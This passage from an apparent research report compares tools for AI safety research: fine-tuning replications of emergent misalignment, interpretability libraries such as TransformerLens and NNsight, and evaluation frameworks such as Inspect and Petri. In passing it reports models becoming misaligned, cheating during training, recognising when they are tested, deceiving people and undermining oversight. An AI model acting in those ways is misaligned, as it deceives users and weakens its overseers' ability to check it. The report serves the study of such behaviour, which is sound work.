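where each λᵢ is the variance along one direction. If all the variation lies along one direction, PR is 1, and if it spreads equally over ten, PR is 10. At the last layer, training on insecure code had reduced the ratio by 10.5%. All the recorded numbers would fit in less than a gigabyte. The model's weights take about 470 gigabytes at two bytes each, so the hard part of such a study is running the model.

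### What general services hide or withdraw

Researchers in all four lines of work use the same few operations: they question a model in text, fine-tune it on a few thousand examples, score the answers with another model or a simple text search, and occasionally average some activations. General infrastructure supports all of this, but the commercial part of it hides information that researchers later wanted.

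OpenAI does not disclose how its service fine-tunes models. Costa and Vicente call the method "full-weight", while *open problems in emergent misalignment*, by two of the emergent-misalignment researchers, says they don't know the method but that it is certainly a parameter-efficient one (the family that includes LoRA). The disagreement matters for subliminal learning, because Nief and colleagues conclude that the effect is an artefact of LoRA, yet Cloud and colleagues found it most consistently when fine-tuning through OpenAI. The two findings are compatible if OpenAI uses something like LoRA, but full-weight fine-tuning would cast doubt on Nief and colleagues' conclusion. Because outsiders can't check which method OpenAI uses, Nief and colleagues studied only open models.

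The service also withholds checkpoints, the copies of a model saved partway through training. With open models, Schreiber and Goldstein could show that misalignment appears late, after the model has learned most of the coding task. Stopping training before it appeared kept 93% of task performance on average. For GPT-4o they had to try a lower learning rate instead, which removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of task performance. Without checkpoints, though, they couldn't tell when the misalignment began.

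Unlike PyTorch, a commercial service can also be withdrawn. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, organisations that had never fine-tuned a model there have been unable to start since May 2026, and existing customers will be unable to create new fine-tuning jobs from 6 January 2027. Fine-tuned versions of GPT-4.1 nano are due to shut down on 23 October 2026, and other fine-tuned models will run only until OpenAI retires their base models. A newcomer can therefore no longer repeat the GPT half of Costa and Vicente's experiment. Researchers can still fine-tune open models with Tinker or local LoRA training, but both emergent misalignment and subliminal learning have been harder to reproduce in those models.

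### The projects that left no paper

These successes don't show how often general tools are enough, because a project that couldn't be done with them would have left no paper. Suppose, with invented numbers, that researchers have 100 ideas and only general tools. If the tools are enough for 90 of the ideas and half of those become papers, there will be 45 papers, and general tools will have been enough for every one. If the tools are enough for only 40 ideas, there will be 20 papers, and general tools will still have been enough for every one.

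Larger surveys also can't include the studies that researchers gave up. *The Use of Open Models in Research* (Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles, 2025) analysed more than 250 publications that needed access to model weights. This collection shows that researchers use open weights a lot, but it covers only published work.

The comments under *open problems in emergent misalignment* give a rare glimpse of attempts that had not become papers:

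- One person trained Gemini 1.5 Flash on the insecure code through Google's fine-tuning service, asked each question five times and found no misalignment. A reply pointed out that five might be too few, since Qwen-Coder gave misaligned answers only about 5% of the time. At that rate, all five answers to a question would look fine in 77% of cases.
- A newcomer with little money reported that the code ran on two types of expensive GPU but not on others, and that the evaluation code had bugs with Llama models.
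- Another person hoped to reproduce the effect in Llama-3.3-70B and then study it with a sparse autoencoder from Goodfire. Someone who had trained that model got one answer proposing a worldwide surveillance state, then nothing as bad in 1,000 more tries. A later comment explained that Llama models do become misaligned with different training data, such as risky financial advice.

Better evaluation software might have helped the newcomer, and the Llama project needed a different dataset. Nothing in the thread suggests that an interpretability library would have made any of these attempts succeed. However, a few anecdotes from people who chose to comment are weak evidence.

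The post allows a somewhat better test because it listed questions for follow-up work soon after the paper came out, before anybody knew which ones would lead to publications. Later teams took up many of them with general tools. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* compares LoRA with full fine-tuning, as the list had suggested. Schreiber and Goldstein tried other models, including base models, which have not been trained as assistants. They also cite Afonin and colleagues, who put examples of bad medical or security advice in the prompt, without any fine-tuning, and got misaligned answers 2 to 17% of the time.

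Researchers went beyond general tools and used dedicated components mainly when they asked how emergent misalignment works inside the model. Wang and colleagues found a "toxic persona" feature that strengthens or weakens this misalignment, and they needed sparse autoencoders to realign a model using such features. Casademunt and colleagues reduced misalignment about tenfold, but they had to train autoencoders for each model and interpret the features by hand.

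Even this test somewhat favours general tools, because people who list open problems tend to think of experiments they already know how to run.

### Tools that only the authors had

The original emergent-misalignment authors may also have used private tools, though little is public about this. One of them, Warncke, built *OpenWeights*, a package for such experiments that anyone can install. It sends fine-tuning and inference jobs to rented GPUs, with commands modelled on OpenAI's, and relies on general software, including vLLM and the fine-tuning library Unsloth. Users can also run jobs on a cluster the developers manage if they hand over their access keys, which Warncke calls "usually a bad idea, but okay if you know us personally". The documentation doesn't link the package to any particular study. Other teams reproduced emergent misalignment through commercial services, so a tool like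 this would have been convenient but not necessary.

AI companies have a larger advantage. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found emergent misalignment after a model learned to cheat during production reinforcement learning, the kind of training companies use for their own products. Outsiders have no access to Anthropic's production training system. Taylor and colleagues studied a narrower version of the question by fine-tuning models on examples of cheating. They also found broader misalignment, though it was weak or absent in two smaller Qwen models.

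Replications also have an advantage over the original work, because they start with a dataset, working settings and the knowledge that there is something to find. *Emergent Misalignment* describes its result as surprising. General tools were enough to run the experiment once somebody had thought of it, but a private tool that made fine-tuning quick could still have affected whether anybody tried it.

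## Tools for reading and changing a model's internals

Averaging activations can show that a model holds some information, but not that the model uses it. To test whether it does, researchers change the activations and check whether the answer changes. Activation patching, a standard way to do this, works with plain PyTorch hooks and with all the main interpretability libraries, so it is a fair test of what each tool adds.

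### Activation patching, step by step

Wu and colleagues, who call the method an interchange intervention, demonstrate it on GPT-2 with the prompts "The capital of Spain is" and "The capital of Italy is". Suppose a researcher suspects that the output of layer 8, at the country's name, tells the model which capital to give. The test has four steps:

1. Run the model on the Spanish prompt (the clean prompt) and store that activation.
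2. Run it on the Italian prompt (the corrupted prompt) and record the answer.
3. Run the Italian prompt again, but overwrite layer 8's output at "Italy" with the stored activation.
4. Measure how far the answer has moved towards Madrid.

The score can be the model's logit for "Madrid" minus its logit for "Rome", where a logit is the raw number a model gives to each possible next word. Then

recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted).

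If the clean prompt scores 3, the corrupted prompt −1 and the patched run 2, recovery is (2 + 1) / (3 + 1) = 0.75, so patching this one activation restores three quarters of the difference. A recovery of 0 means the patch did not change the score. Values below 0 or above 1 are possible, and the ratio means little when the clean and corrupted scores are close together.

Reading activations without changing them can mislead. Wu and colleagues gave the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model sentences such as "Sarah walked because she" and trained linear probes to detect the gender of the name. The probes reached 100% accuracy on almost every component. An intervention trained to swap the gender worked in fewer layers and positions, so a probe can succeed on activations that have no effect on the model's output.

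Each patch tests only one location, so mapping a whole model takes many patches. Wu and colleagues reproduced a well-known study of where GPT2-XL stores facts, using the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown". They added noise to the prompt's first four tokens (the pieces of text a model processes), then restored the clean activations one location at a time. Covering 48 layers, 7 positions and 3 kinds of activation took 1,008 patched runs, which they coded in about 20 lines using pyvene.

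Researchers can avoid most of those runs with an approximation known as attribution patching:

patched − corrupted ≈ (a_clean − a_corrupted) · ∂score/∂a,

where a is the activation and the gradient comes from the corrupted run. Two forward passes and one backward pass then give estimates for every location at once. The estimates can be poor where the score doesn't change in a straight line. PyTorch computes the gradients itself, so the biggest saving of time in this experiment needs no special library.

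### Where plain hooks become awkward

In plain PyTorch, the experiment takes two hooks. One copies the layer's output during the clean run, and the other returns an altered output during the corrupted run. The researcher also has to check that both prompts have the same number of tokens, look up the model's name for the layer, and remove both hooks afterwards. All this takes perhaps an hour the first time.

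Differences between models cause more trouble than the hooks do. Models use different names and package their outputs differently, and the packaging can change. Llama and Qwen layers used to return a tuple, a bundle whose first item held the activations, so hooks read `output[0]`. Since version 4.54 of Hugging Face's transformers library, these layers have returned the activations directly, and `output[0]` now means the first prompt in the batch. A hook that still reads `output[0]` may therefore edit the wrong numbers without raising an error. In *nnterp*, Dumas (2025) reports that the change caused silent bugs in many interpretability experiments but gives no count.

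Hooks can't read some of a model's internal quantities, such as attention probabilities, which determine how much information each token takes from each earlier token. Fast implementations fuse the whole attention step into one GPU operation that never writes out the full table of probabilities, so the researcher has to switch to a slower "eager" implementation and then access them inside the layer's code. Dedicated libraries don't avoid this problem. Users of nnterp must also switch to eager attention, and Dumas warns that access may break if Hugging Face renames a variable.

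A recurrent network calls the same component once per time step, so a hook on that component runs at every step. Wu and colleagues say this is why earlier hook-based libraries could not intervene on such networks. They addressed the problem by keeping a record for each hook and intervening only at the chosen step. A researcher using plain hooks could do the same with a counter.

Models too large for one machine are harder to inspect and modify because each GPU holds only part of the network. The activation a researcher wants may be on another computer, and every GPU has to run the modified computation in step with the others.

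### From Garcon to TransformerLens

By 2021, Anthropic had built Garcon, a system for studying the internals of models too large for one machine. Interpretability researchers usually worked with PyTorch hooks in a notebook, and there was "no obvious way to translate that workflow" to such models (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021, *Garcon*). Garcon runs one process per GPU. One process receives the researcher's request and passes it to the others, they all run it together, and the system gathers the results. Researchers can patch an activation by attaching a function to a named point in the model, much as they would with a PyTorch hook.

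The researcher's function runs on the server, which matters for large experiments. For example, to find the ten inputs that activate each neuron most, the team might run millions of examples and keep only the top ten so far. Elhage and colleagues say that sending all the activations back to the researcher would make such work orders of magnitude slower.

Garcon took only about 1,000 lines of code but relied heavily on the systems Anthropic already had for running models across many machines. The team came to use it for essentially all its interpretability work, including work on models small enough to run in a notebook, because the server kept common models loaded, so new experiments could start quickly. They published the design and invited other laboratories to get in touch, but said their implementation was closely tied to Anthropic's code.

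Nanda helped write that paper before he built TransformerLens, originally called EasyTransformer. He borrowed Garcon's interface but designed TransformerLens for small models. It therefore gave people outside Anthropic the convenience that Anthropic's researchers had come to like, but not the access to very large models that they had built Garcon to provide.

TransformerLens originally reimplemented each supported model inside one standard transformer, so the same code worked on all of them. A call to `run_with_cache` returns the model's output and its activations, stored under names such as `blocks.0.hook_resid_pre`. Patching then takes one run to cache the activations, a short function that inserts the stored value, and a second run with that function attached.

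TransformerLens also simplified the weights as it loaded them, for instance by merging the scaling in a normalisation step into the next matrix. This makes some analyses easier and leaves the model's predictions the same, apart from rounding, but it changes the activations, so a vector measured in TransformerLens may not work on the same model loaded from Hugging Face.

Rewriting every model took a lot of work. Larson (2026), in *TransformerLens 3.0*, calls adding models the biggest pain point of the first two versions. Support for new models lagged behind the field and requests accumulated, though he doesn't say how long a typical model took. Any difference between the rewritten model and the original could also introduce bugs.

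A small grant helped pay for the repair. In Manifund's *TransformerLens bridge funding*, the maintainer Bryce Meyer asked for $10,000 for two months of his own time and $3,000 for a mentee. He already had a proof of concept. Nanda paid for the two months, disclosing that he had created the library and that some of his projects would benefit. Meyer later reported that he had funding for full-time development through the end of the year. He then had to step back. Jonah Larson became the main maintainer in February 2026 and released version 3.0 that April.

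TransformerLens 3.0 keeps the Hugging Face model and wraps it in an adapter that supplies the standard names. It supports 48 architectures and 9,000 models, against about 200 models in version 2. Most of the 9,000 are variants of the same designs, so the rise from roughly two dozen model families to 48 architectures is a fairer measure of the growth. According to the migration guide, the new loader leaves the weights unprocessed unless the user asks otherwise. At release it could not yet spread a model over several GPUs, which the old loader could do.

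### Four other ways to write the experiment

NNsight has always left the model's code unchanged. The researcher opens a block of code and treats the model's internal values as ordinary variables, saving layer 8's output in the clean run and assigning it in the corrupted one. As Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues described it in 2024, NNsight first converted this code into an intervention graph, which recorded which values to read, what to compute from them and where to write the results. An edit cannot depend on a value that the edit itself affects, so a researcher can't use layer 10's output to change layer 8 in the same run. Plain hooks have the same limit, because layer 8 has finished by the time layer 10 runs.

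Because the graph is separate from the model, a researcher can save it or send it to another computer. However, the developers of *vLLM-Lens*, a rival tool, found the graph approach hard to debug.

In pyvene, the researcher describes a patch in a configuration that lists the layer, component and type of change. Others can download the configuration and repeat the intervention exactly. This format is most useful for complicated patches. Wu and colleagues combined activations from "The language of Spain is" and "The capital of Italy is" while the model processed "The capital of Spain is", and "Italian" appeared among its top five answers. They admit that supporting such patches makes pyvene less efficient.

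Besides adding uniform names to NNsight, nnterp tests each model as it loads. It checks that the activations have the right shapes and that interventions change the output. If the user enables access to attention probabilities, it also checks that they sum to 1. Dumas says these checks caught the change in transformers 4.54 on the first day. He acknowledges that they are sanity checks and can miss subtler bugs.

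Captum, a general library from Facebook AI that predates TransformerLens, can also run the basic experiment. Its `LayerFeatureAblation` class replaces part of a layer's output with a reference value and reports how much the model's output falls. A researcher can run it on the corrupted prompt with the clean activations as the reference. It then returns corrupted − patched, and dividing by corrupted − clean gives the recovery. Captum also computes gradients at a chosen layer, which attribution patching requires. It doesn't standardize layer names across language models, so the user still has to find the right layer in each.

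### Speed, memory and correctness

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues timed four libraries on the same machine, patching a batch of 32 examples. These are their results in seconds:

| Library | Loading Llama 3.1 8B | Patching Llama 3.1 8B | Patching GPT2-XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| baukit | 4.5 | 0.352 | 0.073 |
| pyvene | 5.7 | 0.348 | 0.074 |
| TransformerLens | 20.6 | 0.332 | 0.205 |
| NNsight | 6.0 | 0.335 | 0.073 |

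They conclude that researchers with their own hardware should choose by usability and features, which seems right. The one exception they mention is that TransformerLens took about three times as long to load models, probably because it converted the weights. It also took nearly three times as long to patch GPT2-XL, but was the fastest on Llama. The comparison predates TransformerLens 3.0, which no longer converts the weights by default.

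There is less evidence on memory use. Dumas writes that NNsight uses less memory than TransformerLens, citing the NNsight team's analysis, but he reports no measurements of his own, and the team's main comparison covers only time.

For correctness, developers have largely settled on running the original Hugging Face code. NNsight and nnterp always did this, and TransformerLens has done so since version 3.0, with tests that compare each adapter's output with the original model's. This removes the errors that came from rewriting models, but changes in Hugging Face's code can break any of the three libraries.

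### Experiments on a shared public service

The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) lets researchers do this kind of work on models they cannot host themselves. The user adds `remote=True` to an NNsight experiment, and NDIF runs it on a model that its servers have already loaded. For very large models, each GPU receives the whole experiment and applies it to its own slice of the network. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues found that sending an experiment to NDIF added a roughly constant delay, and that for models of 3 billion parameters or more it was faster than running the experiment on the researcher's own computing node.

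They also compared NDIF with Petals, which spreads a model over volunteers' computers. The two performed about equally at ordinary text processing. For patching, NDIF was much faster, because Petals has to send the activations to the user for editing and then back.

Garcon and NDIF differ in whom they can serve. Elhage and colleagues say that several users may share a Garcon server, while Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues say that this is unsafe because the server runs any code a user sends. Both can be right, since colleagues at one company can trust each other more than strangers on a public service can. NDIF accepts intervention graphs instead of arbitrary code, so many people can share one loaded model. But users can study only the models NDIF hosts, and they need authorisation from the model's provider.

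NDIF's funding is good evidence that people without a safety motive would also supply such tools. NSF's $9 million grant is nearly 700 times what Meyer requested for the first two months of work on TransformerLens's new loader, though NDIF is a much larger project. HigherGov's *National Deep Inference Fabric for Large AI Systems*, a federal spending listing, shows about $6.2 million committed under a four-year agreement that began in May 2024. NSF expected NDIF to benefit fields including medicine, neuroscience and linguistics. Its programme also has access to DeltaAI, a publicly funded computing cluster.

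NDIF did have some links to safety. NSF's programme director said that it would help researchers explore what makes language models "safe and secure", and Open Philanthropy supported several of the people who built it. Public money did pay for access to large models, but the award came almost two and a half years after Anthropic described Garcon, so anyone relying on it in 2022 would have had a long wait.

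### Access inside fast inference engines

Researchers limited by their own hardware can use NDIF, or they can read activations inside an inference engine, the software that companies use to serve models quickly. In 2024, engines such as vLLM gave users only text, but several groups have since made the activations accessible too.

Plain hooks work in vLLM, but with complications. To save time, vLLM records a sequence of GPU operations and replays it, and the replay skips any Python hooks. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026) gives a short script that turns this recording off and saves one layer's activations. Its code also has to account for vLLM joining the tokens from all prompts into one long list. *VERS* (2026) reports that vLLM keeps a layer's output in two separate parts, so a hook that changes the model's behaviour has to edit their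 sum. A researcher used to Hugging Face models could easily miss this.

vLLM's own developers then added a way to save activations, for reasons that had little to do with safety. Schmitt-Ulms, in *Extracting hidden states from vLLM*, explains that the feature, included since version 0.18.0, supports speculative decoding. In this technique a small model drafts the next few words and the large model checks them all at once, and developers use the large model's activations heavily in building the small one. A safety researcher can use the same feature to train probes. It covers only the first step of activation patching, though, because it saves activations and doesn't insert them.

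Changing activations at this speed requires an add-on. IBM researchers offer one in *vLLM Hook v0* (2026). They list safety guardrails among its uses, but also better ranking of search results, which has an obvious commercial market. *OrigaMI* (2026) presents a serving system with interpretability built in. In one example, conditional steering, the system reads an activation at one layer and, if the activation meets a condition, adds a vector at a later layer to make the model refuse. The engine has to do both steps in the right order within a single pass.

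vLLM-Lens has a clearer safety purpose. It appears under the UK government's GitHub account and plugs into Inspect, the AI Security Institute's evaluation framework, so that a researcher can run a lie-detection probe during a behavioural test. Its developers generated 1,000 answers with a 30-billion-parameter model and saved one layer's activations. vLLM-Lens was 8.1 times faster than Hugging Face's transformers library, 10.6 times faster than the NNsight version for vLLM and 44.8 times faster than TransformerLens. At those ratios, a job that takes 10 minutes in vLLM-Lens would take 81 minutes with transformers and about seven and a half hours with TransformerLens.

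These figures somewhat overstate the new tool's advantage. The developers ran the test on the cluster they had optimised the tool for, and they found that a forthcoming version of NNsight matched it on one GPU and was 1.9 times slower on four. The test also measured how fast the tools generated whole answers. A patched run needs only one pass through the model, so the figures may not apply to patching.

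The results on very large models matter more. vLLM-Lens ran three lie-detection probes over 371 examples on Kimi K2.5, a trillion-parameter model, in under four and a half minutes on four machines. Its developers cite work by Read and colleagues, who found signs that Kimi K2.5 recognised when it was being tested, but found no such signs in smaller models. If some behaviours appear only at that size, researchers can't study them with a library limited to small models.

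vLLM-Lens reads and changes only the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output. That still allows some patching. Adding a_clean − a_corrupted to the corrupted activation gives a_clean, so a tool that can add a vector at a chosen position can also patch there. Someone who wants to patch a single attention head would need to extend it or use another library.

Companies that sell or publish interpretability work have built similar systems. Goodfire's *Interpretability infra at frontier scale* describes collecting activations from a large model on 3 billion tokens. This would take 347 days at 100 tokens per second, so the company modified SGLang, another fast engine, to reach tens of thousands per second. At 30,000 per second, it takes about 28 hours. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring models' internals, built an engine for its own production work and released it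 as open source (Lin, 2026, *Introducing: interp-engine*).

### Convenience and capability

Most of what TransformerLens, pyvene and nnterp add on a single machine is convenience, meaning that a competent programmer with the same hardware could get the same result from plain hooks in a few days. The libraries shorten the code, supply consistent names and catch some errors. Catching errors is the most valuable of these, because a researcher who doesn't notice a bug won't spend time fixing it. But the libraries have had bugs of their own, and no published count shows whether they prevent more false findings than they cause.

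Coding agents make it easier both to do without a library and to maintain one, and it isn't obvious which effect is larger. The vLLM-Lens developers found that agents could add new hooks to their tool fairly easily, though the agents struggled to reason about vLLM's internals. Larson is working on a tool that uses Claude to draft adapters for new models.

Tools that provide access to very large models let most academics and independent researchers do work they otherwise couldn't, because they have neither the machines nor the distributed software. For Anthropic in 2021, this access was closer to a convenience, since the company had both and needed only another 1,000 lines of code. A large enough speedup can also make new work feasible, since many people who would start a job that finishes by tomorrow would not start one that takes 347 days.

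A public science agency, a large technology company, an interpretability start-up and a government safety body have all supplied this capability. Developers of general infrastructure have so far made the most progress where they had their own use for activations, as with vLLM's feature for speculative decoding. Safety-specific work is most clearly still needed for changing activations, and for combining those changes with tests of behaviour, on models that run across several machines. Even there, IBM's add-on and NDIF suggest that someone else would probably have tried.

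## Software for testing model behaviour

Behavioural testing is the area of safety research where general infrastructure is most likely to be enough. It requires no access to a model's activations, and every company that builds a product on a language model has to do some of it.

General software is enough for tests made up of questions with known answers. EleutherAI's *Language Model Evaluation Harness* is a free program that runs standard benchmarks on models hosted on the user's own machine or by several commercial services. Users can add their own prompts and ways of scoring, so a safety researcher with a list of questions about dangerous chemistry can use it as easily as someone testing school mathematics. Hundreds of papers have used the program, and its standard prompts are public, which makes results easier to compare between papers.

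EleutherAI has kept lm-eval up to date. *lm-eval 0.4.12* (2026), released in May, has a setting that removes the reasoning some models write before they answer. Scoring a benchmark requires only the answer, but safety researchers may care more about the reasoning.

### What a test of dangerous abilities needs

Suppose a government wants to know whether a new model could break into a computer network. Multiple-choice questions about hacking would show what the model knows, but not whether it can carry out an attack. A more realistic test may need:

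- Tool use over many steps, because the model has to run a command, read the result and decide what to try next, perhaps dozens of times.
- A sandbox, because the commands are real.
- A full transcript. A score of zero can mean that the model lacked the skill, that it refused, or that a program it needed was missing.
- Repeated runs, because models respond differently each time, and because network errors and limits on requests interrupt large batches.
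- Grading by a model, for answers that no simple text search can judge.
- Independence from the company that developed the model, which has a financial interest in the result.

A company that sells a coding agent also needs most of this. It doesn't need independence, because it is usually testing its own product and has nobody else to convince.

### One agent evaluation, from dataset to log

Inspect is the evaluation framework that the UK's AI Security Institute released in May 2024. The tutorial in the UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect* documentation includes a shortened version of InterCode, a set of capture-the-flag challenges. These are security puzzles in which the player has to find a hidden piece of text, the flag. The test takes about a dozen lines of code, plus a function that reads in the challenges. It runs as follows:

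1. Inspect loads the dataset. Each sample holds the instructions for one challenge and the files that go with it.
2. It starts a sandbox and copies the files in. This example uses Docker, a general program that runs software in isolated environments called containers.
3. The solver, the part of the evaluation that produces an answer, gives the model its instructions. Here the solver is a ready-made agent called `react`, which has the model reason, use a tool, read the result and repeat.
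4. The model has two tools, one for shell commands and one for Python code. Inspect itself stays outside the container and sends each command in.
5. The model submits what it thinks is the flag. It gets up to three attempts, and the run stops after 30 messages in any case.
6. The scorer checks whether the submitted answer contains the flag.
7. Inspect saves a log, which the researcher can read in a viewer.

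*Inspect AI, An OSS Python Library For LLM Evals* (Husain, 2025) says the log contains the model and solver, every sample with its output and score, the overall results, the number of tokens and any errors. The settings belong in the record because they can change the result a lot. If a model had a 30% chance of finding the flag on each attempt, and the attempts were independent, allowing three attempts would raise its chance to 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. The message limit matters too. A command and its result take two messages, so a limit of 30 leaves room for about 14 commands after the opening instructions.

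Finding the flag needs only a text search. For open-ended answers, Inspect can use a model as the grader, but by default the model under test grades itself. This is convenient for a first try but a poor choice for a test of honesty. The user can choose a different grader, as in one tutorial example where a Google model grades an OpenAI model.

A competent programmer could probably write this single test in a day or two, using Docker and an AI company's ordinary programming interface. A framework saves more work when there are thousands of samples. Husain describes "eval sets", a feature of Inspect that retries failed tasks, keeps finished samples and resumes interrupted runs. BlueDot Impact tells software engineers to expect overnight failures of this kind in safety research.

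### What general tools offered by autumn 2026

The closest general equivalent is *olmo-eval*, a workbench for testing models while they are still in training. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit that develops open language models, released it in June 2026. Its listed features include agents that use tools over several turns, sandboxes through Docker, Podman or the cloud service Modal, and grading by models. These cover most of the list above, and Ai2 built the workbench to develop models, without any stated safety purpose.

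Ai2 released olmo-eval two years after Inspect, but to fill a different gap. In its announcement, *olmo-eval* (2026), Ai2 argues that most existing tools either run established benchmarks on finished models or test models on multi-step problems in a sandbox, and that neither kind keeps up with a model that is constantly changing. The two-year delay is therefore a poor guide to how long safety researchers would have waited without Inspect.

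OpenAI presented its hosted Evals platform more narrowly, as a way for developers to check that a model's outputs met their criteria for style and content, especially when they switched to a new model. It could also test other companies' models, according to OpenAI's *Evaluate external models*. On 3 June 2026 OpenAI announced that it was closing the platform, which gave anyone who had built safety tests there just under six months to move them. Existing tests were to become read-only on 31 October, and the platform was to shut down on 30 November.

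A hosted platform also stores the evaluator's datasets and results on the developer's servers. If the model is closed, the questions have to pass through those servers anyway, so storing them there matters less. But the correct answers and grading instructions do not need to be sent to the developer, and an outside tester may want to keep them private.

OpenAI (2026) recommends Promptfoo as a replacement, a free program that developers can run on their own computers to test and attack AI applications and agents. Other general tools work alongside Inspect. MLflow, a platform for tracking machine-learning experiments, can automatically record an Inspect run, including each tool the model used, the inputs and the result.

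| Need | General tools | Inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Tool use over many steps | olmo-eval runs agents; Promptfoo tests existing ones | Built-in agents, or outside ones such as Claude Code |
| Sandbox | olmo-eval, with Docker, Podman or Modal | Docker, Kubernetes, Modal, Proxmox and others |
| Transcript | MLflow records model and tool calls | Log of every sample, with a viewer |
| Repeated runs | Users can rerun any test | Also retries failures and keeps finished samples |
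| Grading by a model | Built into olmo-eval | Built in, with a choice of grader |
| Independence | Ai2 is a non-profit but develops models; OpenAI has agreed to buy Promptfoo | A state body and a non-profit develop it |

By late 2026, a researcher without Inspect could have built most of an agent evaluation from general-purpose components. Doing so in mid-2024 would have meant writing much more code.

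Inspect has since become part of the general infrastructure. Hugging Face's *Lighteval*, a toolkit for evaluating models of any kind, can run tests through several other programs, and its developers list Inspect as the preferred one. Inspect therefore also benefits people with no interest in safety, and an estimate based only on safety researchers' hours would miss that benefit.

### Why the institute built Inspect

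The reasons the institute gave in 2024 had more to do with sharing than with missing features. In *Case study*, written while he led Inspect's development, Allaire says the main purpose was to give researchers, governments, safety organisations and AI companies a technical base for collaboration. He chose open source partly so that outsiders could check the methods. The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, spoke of a "shared, accessible approach to evaluations", according to TechRepublic's *U.K.'s AI Safety Institute Launches Open-Source Testing Platform*. In a talk that Husain summarised a year later, Allaire emphasised reproducibility, meaning that others should be able to run the same test with one command and get comparable results.

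These goals depend on many organisations using the same program, so it wouldn't be enough for each to have a good one of its own. Sharing a framework removes the need to convert tests between formats. Four groups with four frameworks could need 12 kinds of conversion, from each group's format into the other three.

When the UK AI Security Institute released its sandboxes, it said in *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* that no existing solution was secure, scalable and flexible enough for testing agents. Some, for instance, ran Python code safely but gave the agent no access to the internet or to files. The institute doesn't name the products it considered or report a comparison, so outsiders can't check how far existing products fell short.

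The toolkit relies on general software. Its three plugins connect Inspect to Docker, to Kubernetes (which manages large numbers of containers) and to Proxmox (which runs virtual machines, a stronger form of isolation). The institute contributed the plugins and guidance on which one to use. The guidance divides isolation into three questions: which tools the model may use, whether it could break out into the host computer, and what it can reach over the network. A test in which the model only answers questions needs little protection in any of these areas, but a test of whether it can escape its sandbox needs strong protection.

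Most software companies do not deliberately run programs that might try to escape, so this guidance probably had few commercial buyers in 2024. That may change as companies give agents more access to their systems. Misconfigured external test environments caused several incidents in 2026, which shows that isolation needs care but does not settle who should build it.

### Who uses it and who maintains it

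The institute uses Inspect for many of its own evaluations of advanced models. It says it also helped its American counterpart, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), adopt the sandboxes, along with the non-profits METR and Apollo Research, which test advanced models for dangerous abilities and deception. Husain's notes on Allaire's talk also list Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Grok's developer, xAI, as users of Inspect, but don't give the share of each company's testing that runs on it.

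More than 100 outside people had contributed code by June 2025. A year later, the UK AI Security Institute's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook* reported over 240 contributors. These figures show that people find the software useful enough to improve, but not what they would have used otherwise.

The institute now develops Inspect with Meridian Labs, a non-profit that Allaire founded. Another non-profit, Generality Labs, maintains Inspect Evals, a companion collection of more than 200 ready-made tests. Generality Labs' *inspect-evals 0.22.0* states that the project now accepts code only from approved contributors and asks everyone else to report problems, with logs that demonstrate them. The project's Manifund page lists its users as including the institute, CAISI, METR and individual researchers, some of whom modify the tests for their own experiments.

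A serious evaluation also requires more than a framework. Researchers need somewhere to run untrusted code, a way to control what they spend on model providers, and computers for the largest open-weight models. The institute says every team attempting this work builds such infrastructure from scratch, and in June 2026 it published its own methods, with code where it could. Even with Inspect available, teams were evidently still duplicating work, now on the systems around it.

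### Vivaria and the move to Inspect

METR built and open-sourced its own evaluation software, Vivaria. Users can run an agent on a task, look through its actions and its requests to the model, comment on important moments, change the agent and try again. Vivaria stores the results in a database for analysis. Inspect has many of the same features, and METR now recommends it for new projects and is winding down development of Vivaria.

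Apollo Research had developed a third framework over about a year and used it to run tens of thousands of samples. *Apollo is adopting Inspect* explains why Apollo replaced it with Inspect after a three-month trial. Converting its tests into its partners' formats had been painful, and it thought several organisations should solve problems like secure sandboxes together. But it also expected to lose some control over the design, wait longer for new features and spend perhaps weeks moving its existing tests. A general framework might also be more complicated than one built for Apollo's own needs.

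The institute's later summary of this decision overstates what Inspect offered at the time. According to the institute, Apollo cited "features which would take us months to build ourselves", specifically secure sandboxes and interpretability tools. In its announcement, Apollo used those words for features it *expected* Inspect to add. The extra features it could already use included web browsing and an approval mode, in which a person checks an agent's actions, and Apollo said it didn't necessarily need all of them yet. Apollo has not said whether Inspect ended up saving it months of work.

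So three safety organisations wrote similar software within a short period, and two of them then stopped. This duplication took up the time of engineers who are hard to hire, but it also had some of the benefits of competition. By the time of the trial, Apollo knew from its own framework what it needed, and could compare Inspect with something that worked. The Inspect team had a reason to respond, and Apollo reports that the team sometimes added a requested feature by the next morning. There is less evidence that Inspect gained from Vivaria, since neither METR nor the institute says that Inspect borrowed anything from it.

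METR and Apollo could already test agents without Inspect, which weakens the simplest argument for its value, that safety organisations needed it to do so. They gained a shared format and less code to maintain, but had to do the work of switching. Crowding out did little harm here, because METR's engineers kept working on evaluations and have built a cloud platform on top of Inspect. Small groups that had never written a framework gained much more, because they would otherwise have had to write one or learn somebody else's private code.

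### Petri and the search for unexpected behaviour

The capture-the-flag test has a known answer. Researchers also want to find misbehaviour that they haven't thought to look for, and a fixed set of questions is not much help with that. Anthropic's tool Petri has one model test another:

1. A researcher writes a seed instruction, which is a short description of a situation to explore.
2. An "auditor" model acts out the situation in conversation with the model under test.
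3. A "judge" model reads the transcript and scores it for behaviours such as deception or flattery.

Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) reports a first trial with 111 seed instructions and 14 leading models. Running each instruction once on each model would produce 1,554 conversations, far more than a small team could hold and read by hand. The models deceived people, undermined oversight, reported wrongdoing to outsiders and helped with misuse. The trial shows that such behaviour can occur in a wide range of models, but not how often it occurs in normal use, because researchers write seed instructions to create situations where something might go wrong.

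The judge's errors can also distort a result when the behaviour is rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 of 10,000 transcripts contain deception. A judge that catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 2% of the others will flag 90 + 198 = 288 transcripts. The reported rate would be 2.9% instead of 1%, and fewer than a third of the flagged transcripts would contain deception. Somebody therefore has to read at least a sample of the flagged transcripts.

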